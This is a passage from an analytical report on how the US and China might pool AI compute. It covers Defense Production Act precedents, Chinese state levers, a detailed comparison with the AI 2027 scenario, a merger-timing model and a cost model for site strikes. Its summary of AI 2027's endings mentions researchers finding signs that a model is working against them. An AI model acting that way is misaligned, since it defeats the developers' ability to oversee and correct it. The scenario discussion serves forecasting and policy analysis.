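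Hegseth never tested either theory. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare, and chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government, which distanced the government from a leading laboratory. This could have reduced Anthropic's compute if it had deterred its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also defense contractors. But Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic in April, and the Colossus deal followed in May.

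The dispute also drew criticism from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). A president who wanted to pool compute would need that consensus, because Congress has to keep renewing the Act.

In 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering power of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. The same executive order required companies to disclose the location and size of very large computing clusters, which would have helped a pooling project find the chips. The order did not transfer any compute, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because outside estimates of each laboratory's compute are so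 uncertain, a government planning to pool chips would probably need to restore a similar reporting requirement.

In 2026 the administration used the Act mainly for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces spending from the previous year's $1 billion fund. Up to $425 million was for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal in California and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Up to $50 million was for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, which should add about 290 megawatts of capacity within two years.

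That much power could run about 350,000 H100e of GB200s, not counting cooling, but the new lines will serve the utility's ordinary customers. The coal plants might also help data centers by adding to the general electricity supply. Republicans in contested elections appeared at several of the announcements, according to Roll Call, so military or AI needs may not have been the only reason for choosing these projects. Still, President Trump has formally declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defense, and the government could use that finding to connect a national AI project to the grid faster.

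The closest thing to an American national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science from federal supercomputers and data, with help from private companies. The department's largest planned AI system, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, or 4 percent of what the five AI laboratories used at the end of 2025. The mission pools the government's own compute but not the AI laboratories' chips.

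### What China's government could do

China's government can influence companies without owning or seizing them. The Communist Party has committees inside large private firms, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of several internet companies. In 2021 one such investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received a seat on its board. The party also appoints the heads of the three state-owned telecom carriers, so it could tell them to rent AI chips to a chosen laboratory without needing a new law or a court case.

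In a crisis the government could go further. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities when the country's sovereignty, unity or security is under threat. Owners must comply and are entitled to compensation for direct losses. The national legislature's standing committee has to approve the mobilization, but this requirement is unlikely to delay a decision the party leadership has already made.

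Directing new chips to one project may be more useful than requisitioning chips already in use. If Beijing gave one company the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong and the 0.9 million H100e that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, the company would gain 1.5 million H100e, and nobody else would lose chips already in use. That gain is nearly four times what ByteDance probably had inside China at the end of 2025. The company would still have only about a fifth of the compute Epoch AI expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2026.

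In 2024 China's government set up the third phase of its main semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund invests in chipmaking and its suppliers, which increases the number of chips China can make in later years but doesn't determine who gets to use them.

The government also steers where data centers go. Under "East Data, West Compute", a program that began in 2022, it chose eight regional hubs and ten clusters for new data centers, many of them in western and northern areas with cheap electricity. Horinger, the site of Huawei's campus, is one of the clusters. In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centers across the country under common standards by 2028, so that customers can find and rent spare capacity anywhere on the network.

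This would make pooling easier, because a state project could see which chips were free and send work to them through one system. But the network is designed as a market with many buyers and sellers. It leaves ownership with companies and local governments, and much of the most useful capacity belongs to internet companies that need it themselves.

Chinese provinces compete for industries that Beijing favors, which has led many to build small computing centers poorly suited to large training runs. Xi Jinping complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A national project would require some provinces to give up chips they had bought to attract local businesses.

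Companies have also worked around official preferences that would slow them down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips after the authorities encouraged it to, but went back to Nvidia's because of persistent technical problems. DeepSeek still used Huawei's chips for inference. A state project could order its engineers to keep trying, but this would delay the project.

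## How scenario forecasts model national centralization

No government had pooled its country's AI compute by December 2026, so the most detailed accounts of how it might happen are stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI takes over AI research during 2027 and gives each side's share of the world's compute. In the story, China pools most of its compute and still can't catch up, but that result depends on a few uncertain compute shares.

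### China's merger in *AI 2027*

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has about 3 million H100e, or 12 percent of the world total, and its leader decides to nationalize AI research.

The merger takes about a year. At first the Chinese companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they also share models and divide tasks among their data centers, so one campus might train a model while another generates synthetic data. Eventually the best researchers all join a group led by DeepCent.

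In the scenario, this group uses almost half of China's compute from mid-2026. Much of the rest runs social media recommendations and other services, or sits in small, scattered clusters. The government also sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, a share that rises to more than 90 percent by the end of the year. Some chips go elsewhere because companies had already ordered them for other purposes.

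The government concentrates China's compute in little more than a year by directing new chips to Tianwan, while leaving most chips already in use where they are. By February 2027 the national stock has doubled in about a year, so half of it is new. Eighty percent of the new chips are at Tianwan, which gives the zone 2 million H100e, or 40 percent of the national stock. By August it has 5 million H100e, or 60 percent.

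### From a national ratio of 7 to a project ratio of 2

In August 2027 American companies have 70 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, a national ratio of 7. OpenBrain alone has 20 percent of the world's compute, so its project share is 20/70, or 29 percent. If DeepCent can use everything China has, then

project ratio = (70 × 0.29) / (10 × 1.00) ≈ 2

Pooling removes most of the sevenfold gap but can't close it, because OpenBrain has twice as much compute as all of China.

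In the main text of the story, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, but a footnote gives the figure as 75 percent, with 60 percent at Tianwan and 15 percent at other sites that do less important work. DeepCent doesn't use sites that are poorly protected against American hackers. The project ratio is 2.7 if DeepCent uses 75 percent.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have DeepCent progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, and they attribute this mainly to DeepCent's lack of compute. That is a large effect for a compute gap of this size. If the exponent α is between 0.3 and 0.8, the range suggested earlier, a project with 2.7 times the compute would progress 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, and one with twice the compute would progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Better AI probably explains part of the difference. OpenBrain's AI researchers make its progress 25 times as fast as it would be without them,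 while DeepCent's, which are based on a stolen older model, make its progress 10 times as fast.

The story also has DeepCent solving its hardware problems quickly. Its chips come from several makers and its software is worse than OpenBrain's, but it uses the stolen model to bring utilization close to the American level within about a month. This is optimistic because no published test has combined such different chips at frontier scale, although AI as capable as the stolen model might do the work much faster than today's engineers.

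### What happens in the two endings

In the scenario AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, or from two to five times China's total. The plan leaves out America's remaining 20 percent of world compute because it is too scattered, too hard to secure or too important where it is.

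OpenBrain would then have 71 percent of American compute, which is close to DeepCent's 75 percent of Chinese compute in the footnote. Because the two shares are almost the same, the ratio of OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's would be 6.7, close to the ratio of 7 between American and Chinese compute.

The transfer happens in only one of the story's two endings. The endings diverge in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it.

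In the race ending, the committee keeps using the model, and the story describes no transfer of compute. OpenBrain doesn't need one to stay ahead, and its lead over DeepCent grows from two months to three by November.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a weaker one that it can monitor, and loses its lead as a result. In November the president uses the Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in exchange for places in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that without this cooperation the transfer would be a political and legal nightmare. The companies' shareholders would give up hardware worth many billions of dollars, and might be less cooperative than the leaders.

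Even with five times China's compute, OpenBrain regains its lead slowly. The two projects have about equally capable AI in December 2027. By February 2028, AI speeds up research 200-fold at OpenBrain and 150-fold at DeepCent, partly because of American cyberattacks. Each multiplier is relative to the project's own pace without AI, so the difference in actual speed could be larger. In this ending, pooling American compute mostly makes up for the time OpenBrain spent on safety.

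### How the compute supplement produces the shares

The shares come mainly from Romeo Dean's compute supplement to the scenario, which derives them in three steps:

1. **World total.** Dean assumes that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that production grows 1.65-fold. The world's stock then grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.
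2. **Owners.** Dean starts from purchases in 2024 and announced spending for 2025, then estimates who will expand fastest. Google's share of the world total slips from 21 to 18 percent, for example, while xAI's rises from 2 to 9 percent.
3. **Users.** Dean assigns rented chips to the laboratories that use them and estimates how much Google and Meta give their own laboratories. OpenAI, which stands in for the leading company, goes from 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027.

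Dean estimates that China had about 14 percent of world compute in 2024. He counts all the chips owned by China's four largest internet companies, 9 percent of the world total, and adds half of the chips owned outside America and China, because many of those were in Malaysia and Singapore and probably served Chinese users. He expects China's share to be about 13 percent in 2027, with 90 percent of it going to the national project, which would then have 12 percent of world compute.

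In the story, China's total is 10 percent. Applying Dean's 2024 method to his projection of who will own chips in 2027 gives 10.5 percent, so the supplement can support either number. If the Chinese project has 12 percent of world compute, the project ratio is 1.7 instead of 2. The supplement also gives two figures for the share of China's compute used to develop advanced AI in 2024, 20 percent in one place and 40 percent in another, so it is unclear how concentrated that compute was to begin with.

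Dean calls the estimates of world compute and national shares "uncertain but informed", but the estimates of how OpenBrain, the leading company, divides its chips internally only a "best guess". That division strongly affects how much compute is left for research. Dean forecasts that OpenBrain will use 18 percent of its compute to serve customers in the third quarter of 2027. Even if DeepCent had all of China's 10 percent of world compute and used none of it to serve customers, OpenBrain would have 1.6 times as much compute for everything else. If OpenBrain instead used half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the two companies would have the same amount left for other uses.

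The AI Futures Project used different numbers again in *Why America Wins*, its answer to readers who thought the scenario underrated China. The table compares the versions.

| Version | National ratio | Chinese project's share of the world | American leader's share | Project ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, August 2027, main text | 7 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Story, August 2027, footnote | 7 | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 |
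| Compute supplement, end of 2027 | about 6 | 12% | 20% | 1.7 |
| *Why America Wins* | 5 | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 |
| Slowdown ending, after the transfer | 7 | 7.5–10% | 50% | 5–6.7 |

The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because they have China centralizing almost all its compute while America barely centralizes. But in *Why America Wins*, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and pools only two-thirds of it. If China pooled all of it, it would match a leading American company with 15 percent. America's lead in this version is safe only if China leaves much of its compute unpooled or the leading American company gets close to 20 percent.

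### Did the forecast underrate Chinese chips?

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, opens with the criticism that Dean's section on chip production hardly mentions China. A Huawei system that links hundreds of Ascend chips closely enough to run very large models fast prompted the discussion. Huawei announced the system a week after *AI 2027* came out.

The criticism is right about that section, which deals mostly with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its memory suppliers. But the scenario does count Chinese chips in the national total. Its total of 3 million H100e for mid-2026 includes 0.8 million H100e from 2 million Huawei chips made in the previous year.

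Someone who worked on the forecast made this point in reply, and added that Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware American companies could buy. American companies were also investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. Another participant in the CloudMatrix discussion noted that Huawei still depended on imported memory and processors. Huawei had parts for about 1.1 million chips, which would have matched one American site, Stargate Abilene, as planned for summer 2026.

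Later estimates suggest the scenario was, if anything, generous to Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 as a very aggressive assumption, and finds that even this many would provide only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 0.88 million H100e in 2026, which is slightly more compute than in the scenario, but about half a year later. It also thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

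The criticism is stronger for the 2030s. The reply in the discussion concedes that China might overtake America in compute after 2030. By then China may have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest features on chips, while America may be short of electricity. *Why America Wins* likewise says a takeoff in the 2030s would put China in a strong position.

### Who pools in other scenarios

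*IV. The Project*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, describes the United States pooling its AI resources before it is forced to. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location.

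His main reasons are security and control. He argues that no startup can keep Chinese spies out, and that private executives shouldn't command what could become the most powerful military technology. On this view, the project would go ahead even if pooling didn't speed up research. The project would also gather "every GPU we can find".

The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction hasn't passed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of his eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. Their survival weakens the case for a secret national project, because a rival with less compute can start from models that others have published.

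The two scenarios in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) differ in China's access to foreign chips and American models, not in whether either country pools its compute. In the first, America tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models through distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, China keeps its access and is only a few months behind.

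Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. At that ratio, an American laboratory with more than 9 percent of its country's compute would have more than China could assemble by pooling its entire AI sector's compute. OpenAI already had 14 to 18 percent of American compute. Tight controls could therefore make Chinese pooling much less important, while China would have more compute to pool under loose ones. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back.

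Europe 2031 forecasts compute by region, not by individual project. In its default scenario for 2031, America has a little under 70 percent of world compute (measured in gigawatts), China has 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries 11 percent. In a more hopeful version, Europe's share rises to 15 percent, mostly because America's share is smaller.

Europe would have to pool compute across countries as well as companies. In the default scenario, France would have 37 percent of Europe's compute by 2031, but only about 2 percent of the world's. Europe as a whole would have 5 percent of the world's compute, less than half the share OpenAI was expected to have at the end of 2026. With 15 percent, Europe could match that share only if nearly every country put its chips into the same project.

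| Scenario | Who pools | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, both endings | China | Mid-2026 to August 2027 | State-led merger, new chips sent to one site |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | America as well | November 2027 | Defense Production Act, with the companies' consent |
| Situational Awareness | America | By 2027 or 2028 | Merger or joint venture with the government |
| Anthropic's 2028 | Nobody | – | Export controls and distillation decide the gap |
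| Europe 2031 forecast | Nobody | – | New data centers change regional shares |

### *AI 2027* compared with events so far

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about American compute than about Chinese centralization. The table compares its figures with the earlier real-world estimates. The world total for the end of 2026 is a projection based on continued growth at Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year.

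| Quantity | Scenario | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 66 million sold |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2026 | 14% | about 13% (OpenAI) |
| Compute inside China, mid-2026 | 3 million H100e | at most 2.2 million |
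| Largest project's share of Chinese compute, mid-2026 | almost 50% | perhaps 20% (ByteDance) |
| Largest Chinese site | 2 million H100e, February 2027 | about 0.12 million, November 2026 |

China had about 6 percent of the world's compute in mid-2026, half its share in the scenario. It had fewer chips than in the scenario, and the rest of the world had more.

These errors would nearly cancel out if China did pool its compute. It might have 3.6 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2026, excluding chips stored in Hong Kong. Pooling three-quarters of that would give its largest project 2.7 million, compared with about 7 million for OpenAI, a project ratio of 2.6. The scenario's ratio for August 2027 is 2.7 with the same degree of pooling. The ratios are close because the real national ratio is about 14, twice the scenario's, but OpenAI's share of American compute is only about half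 of OpenBrain's.

China hasn't pooled its compute, though. If ByteDance still has a fifth of the compute inside the country, OpenAI has about 10 times as much compute as ByteDance. Beijing has steered chips and data centers without merging the companies that use them. The largest known site has less than a tenth of the compute that Tianwan is supposed to have within months.

China's leaders may not want the kind of project the story describes. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes a similar strategy in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. China would try to catch up in chips over about ten years, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and try to lead in applying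 AI. A government with that plan has little reason to take chips away from its economy. It could change its mind if a takeoff began, but it would then start pooling chips more than a year later than in the story.

In the scenario, one American company is clearly ahead, and only the government gathers compute from that company's rivals. In reality, OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors, and both gather compute by renting it, without government orders.

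*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario sets in August 2027 would happen around November 2028. But the estimate covers only one year, and progress may have sped up since.

A later takeoff could help China. An early draft of Europe 2031's forecast reports that the AI Futures Project now puts America's share of world compute at 87 percent in 2026 and China's at 11 percent, changing to 84 and 16 percent by the end of the decade. If China pooled all its compute, it could match an American project that used up to 13 percent of American compute in 2026, or up to 19 percent in 2030. If these shares are measured in gigawatts, as Europe 2031's own are, they overstate China's computing power. Epoch AI's forecast for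 Huawei also suggests that China's position could get worse before 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues did not mean the slowdown ending, with its single American project, as a recommendation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project instead proposed that America and China agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and publish nearly everything except the models themselves.

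## How long pooling takes compared with a fast takeoff

In *AI 2027*, China takes about a year to merge its AI companies, but AI takes only nine months to go from outperforming the best human coders to outperforming people at every mental task. A country that started pooling its compute only after such a takeoff began could easily finish too late. Past mergers, court cases and data center projects suggest that pooling takes between two months and more than a year, depending mostly on how much the project tries to combine.

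### The steps and how long they have taken

Someone first has to notice that a takeoff has begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The result surprised even specialists such as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts from less than three months earlier had given a speedup this large a chance of under 4 percent.

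Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a government relying on public reports would know less than the company and find out later.

The table gives a real case for each step.

| Step | Real case | Time |
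|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the takeoff | Anthropic's estimate to METR's report, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Deciding to act | Pearl Harbor to the end of civilian car production, 1941–42 | 2 months |
| Legal challenge | Truman's steel seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling, 1952 | 55 days |
| Moving customers off | Google Cloud's standard notice before it ends a service | 12 months |
| Clearing staff | Typical American top-secret clearance, around 2024 | 8 months |
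| Securing a site | Choice of Los Alamos to the laboratory's opening, 1942–43 | 5 months |
| Porting software | Apple's move from PowerPC to Intel processors, 2005–06 | 14 months |
| Merging research teams | Merger of Google Brain and DeepMind to their first Gemini model, 2023 | 7½ months |

Many of these steps can overlap, and a determined government could shorten several of them. Lawsuits don't always stop the work. President Trump's emergency tariffs of April 2025 stayed in force for about ten months before the Supreme Court struck them down. Customers can lose their service much faster than their contracts suggest. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. Staff can start before their clearances arrive. Robert Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months when the army ordered his clearance in July 1943.

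Production orders work quickly when a factory already makes something similar. In March 2020 the government ordered General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. GM had already begun preparing with an established manufacturer, so it shipped the first ones within three weeks. It took until the end of August to deliver them all. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which started from an empty site in 1941, took about three years to reach its target of a bomber an hour.

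Data centers show the same difference. CoreWeave cut its installation time from three months to weeks during 2025, but only for buildings that were ready. Fortune (2025) reported that the company lowered its revenue forecast that November because an outside developer was late with a site. The record for a large new site is xAI's first Colossus data center, which Elon Musk said took 122 days in total, according to Fortune (2024). Only 19 of those days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training, according to Lockwood. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that doubling the site to about 200,000 chips took roughly 92 more days.

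xAI saved time by reusing an empty factory. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites around 15 months for large clusters built by companies such as Oracle and Crusoe.

Software and people are harder to speed up. Apple kept old programs running on its new processors by translating their instructions, but if translation slowed a training run much, it would defeat the purpose of pooling. AI coding agents might port software much faster than Apple's engineers did, and Anthropic already has software for three makes of chip.

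A year after announcing the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, Google was still moving model-building teams into the combined laboratory. The two labs already had the same parent company, so their merger should have been easier than one between competitors.

A full merger of several laboratories therefore probably takes at least six months from the order to normal operation. Lending chips that are already running is much faster. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 took about two months.

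### How long a takeoff might last

The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human coder faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August and superintelligence in December. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each stage would take if only people did the research, and then how much AI would shorten it. People would need about 3.5 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. With AI speeding up progress 5-fold at the start of that stage and 25-fold at the end, the stage takes about four months.

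Kokotajlo and colleagues think the whole takeoff could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from less than two months to almost four years.

AI Futures Project's newer model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives more weight to the shortage of compute for experiments. In its median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last if only AI's judgment about what to research is improving. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a 30 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60 percent chance within three years.

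Others expect takeoff to take decades. They argue that limited compute will slow AI research, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories will slow AI's effects on the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's answer to the compute argument, that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. About half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms.

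Recent measurements favor the shorter estimates, at least for work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how many hours skilled people need for tasks that AI succeeds at half the time, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That figure doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. If the trend continued through a six-month merger, it would be about 86 hours by the end, or roughly two working weeks.

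AI does worse when a task requires judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's tests with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the task lengths OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

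The faster progress at Anthropic is harder to dismiss because it concerns actual research output. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance at a little under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

A takeoff that starts early could still be long. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labor has already accelerated progress without a matching acceleration in compute, which rules out the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck. A bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without an intelligence explosion, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. If better software alone keeps accelerating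 progress, Davidson's simple model reaches superintelligence in about a year.

### When a merger pays for itself

Suppose pooling takes D months and reduces the leading laboratory's research speed by a fraction δ (delta) while it lasts. Afterward the project has k times the compute and progresses k^α times as fast, where α measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. If T months remain when the merger begins, it pays off if

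(k^α − 1) × (T − D) > δ × D

The left side is the extra research after the merger and the right side is the research lost during it, both in months of work at the laboratory's original speed. Solving for T gives

T > D × (1 + δ / (k^α − 1))

Merging the five largest American laboratories would multiply the leader's compute by about 3.5. If α is 0.5, the merger takes six months and the laboratory loses 30 percent of its output in the meantime, then

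T > 6 × (1 + 0.3 / 0.87) ≈ 8.1 months

The 30 percent is a guess that allows for researchers spending time on reorganization and for chips sitting idle while engineers move work between them. In the table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Time that must remain |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months |
| α of 0.3 | 9.9 months |
| α of 0.8 | 7.0 months |
| Output loss of 10% | 6.7 months |
| Output loss of 60% | 10.1 months |
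| Twice the compute instead of 3.5 times | 10.3 months |
| Five times the compute | 7.5 months |
| Merger takes 3 months | 4.0 months |
| Merger takes 12 months | 16.1 months |

The length of the merger matters most, because the threshold rises in proportion to it. The threshold can never be shorter than the merger, since no amount of extra compute helps if it arrives after the takeoff is over.

The threshold stays the same if research is accelerating, as long as the extra compute multiplies research speed by the same factor at every stage. Work lost early slows everything that follows, but the later boost multiplies a faster rate of research, and these two effects cancel out at the threshold.

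If the merger began on the first day of a nine-month takeoff, it would bring superintelligence forward by less than two weeks. But recognizing the need for a merger and deciding to go ahead would probably take up part of the nine months. If this took three and a half months, as in the table of real cases, five and a half months would be left, and the merger would slow the project down. The laboratory would also lose 1.8 months of progress during a six-month merger, which is almost all of the American company's two-month lead in *AI 2027*.

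### Lending chips before merging teams

Experiments don't need fast links between sites, so a project can avoid most of the delay by sending them to outside data centers and leaving those centers' owners, staff and most customers in place. If this doubles the laboratory's compute after two months and reduces its output by only 5 percent until then, the threshold falls to 2.2 months.

The project could also start with experiments and complete the full merger by the sixth month. Between the second month and the sixth, it would have twice the compute but lose 30 percent of its speed to reorganizing, so it would move about as fast as before (1.41 × 0.7 ≈ 1). The table shows how long each approach would take to reach superintelligence.

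| Without pooling | Full merger | Outside experiments only | Experiments first, then merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 9 months | 8.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 18 months | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| 45 months | 27.8 | 32.5 | 26.9 |

In a nine-month takeoff, outside experiments alone save two months, far more than a full merger does. A full merger is better only if the takeoff would otherwise last more than 18 months. Nobody knows how long the takeoff will last, so starting with experiments is safer, and the project can decide on a merger later.

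This calculation assumes that the laboratory's software already runs on the borrowed chips. If porting it took four months, outside experiments would start helping only after that.

### Preparing in advance

Governments already arrange to borrow private equipment at short notice. Under America's Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft for emergencies in exchange for government business in normal times, and must provide them within a day or two of being called. In August 2021 the Pentagon used 18 of these airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan.

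A similar arrangement for compute could set the price in advance, list the chips each company would lend and specify which customers would lose service first. Companies could test their software on one another's chips, and key researchers could get clearances early. If this preparation cut the merger to two months and the output loss to 15 percent, the threshold would fall from 8.1 months to 2.3.

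The preparations would go out of date quickly, because companies keep buying new kinds of chips and changing their training software, so they would need regular tests, perhaps for years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gave a date about five years later than Lifland and colleagues now expect for a superhuman AI researcher. Preparing for 2027 would cost little compared with the laboratories' spending on chips, even if the takeoff came in 2032.

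### Does a state that directs its companies save time?

China's government could skip most of the bargaining and litigation and order cloud companies to drop customers immediately. But the US Supreme Court settled the steel case in only 55 days, so this might save just a couple of months. If a six-month merger took four months instead, the threshold would fall from 8.1 months to 5.4.

China would still have to combine research teams and port software, and the porting could take longer there because its chips are harder to program. If the slower porting added six months to the shortened merger, the merger would take ten months and the threshold would rise to 13.4. State-owned companies also take time to merge. China's two largest train makers, for example, took about five months to combine after publishing their plan in December 2014.

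Beijing would save the most time by sending new chips to one project, as it does in *AI 2027*, because no customers would have to be moved off them. But central control can also cause delays, as it did when Beijing held up imports of the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

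## Sabotage, military strikes and espionage against a centralized project

In *AI 2027*, the guarded zone at Tianwan holds about 80 percent of the compute China's national project uses by August 2027, so one successful attack there could end the project. An attacker can also disrupt a project's work without destroying much, or steal its models and methods. Centralizing affects each of these dangers differently, and the effects depend largely on whether a project puts its chips in one place or only under one management.

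### One site or several

Suppose a project divides compute worth V equally among n sites. One successful strike then destroys V / n, which is everything if there is one site and a quarter if there are four. But each site costs money to defend and connect. If F is that cost per site and S is the number of successful strikes the project should expect, then

expected cost = S × V / n + n × F

The total is lowest when n is about √(S × V / F). At $26,000 per H100e, the 6.1 million H100e that the five largest American laboratories used at the end of 2025 would be worth about $160 billion. The table assumes an S of 0.1 and a cost of $1 billion per site, both invented for illustration.

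| Sites | Share lost in one strike | Expected loss | Defense and links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $16 billion | $1 billion | $17 billion |
| 4 | 25% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 10 | 10% | $1.6 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 20 | 5% | $0.8 billion | $20 billion | $20.8 billion |

Four sites are best under these assumptions. If each site cost only $100 million to defend and connect, or if strikes were ten times as likely, the best number would be about 13. The formula includes only the value of the hardware. In a takeoff, the lost time could matter more, which would favor more sites. If the exponent α is 0.5, losing one of four sites slows research by 13 percent, while a project with only one site stops if it loses that site.

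A single site can have stronger defenses for the same money. Even so, four sites reduce the expected loss from one attack unless their weaker defenses make the attack more than four times as likely to succeed. If an attacker struck all four, and each strike had a 50 percent chance of success, the expected loss would be half the compute, the same as for one strike on a single site. But the chance of losing everything would fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent if the strikes' outcomes were independent.

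Merging projects without moving their chips makes the combined project less vulnerable to any one strike, because each site holds a smaller share of its compute. A strike on Stargate Abilene would destroy about 15 percent of OpenAI's expected compute at the end of 2026, but only about 4 percent of the compute of a merged project 3.5 times as large. China's Ulanqab site would likewise hold less than 5 percent of the 2.7 million H100e that a Chinese project might pool. Sending all new chips to one campus, the quickest way for a state to build a large project, makes the project far more vulnerable.

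### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

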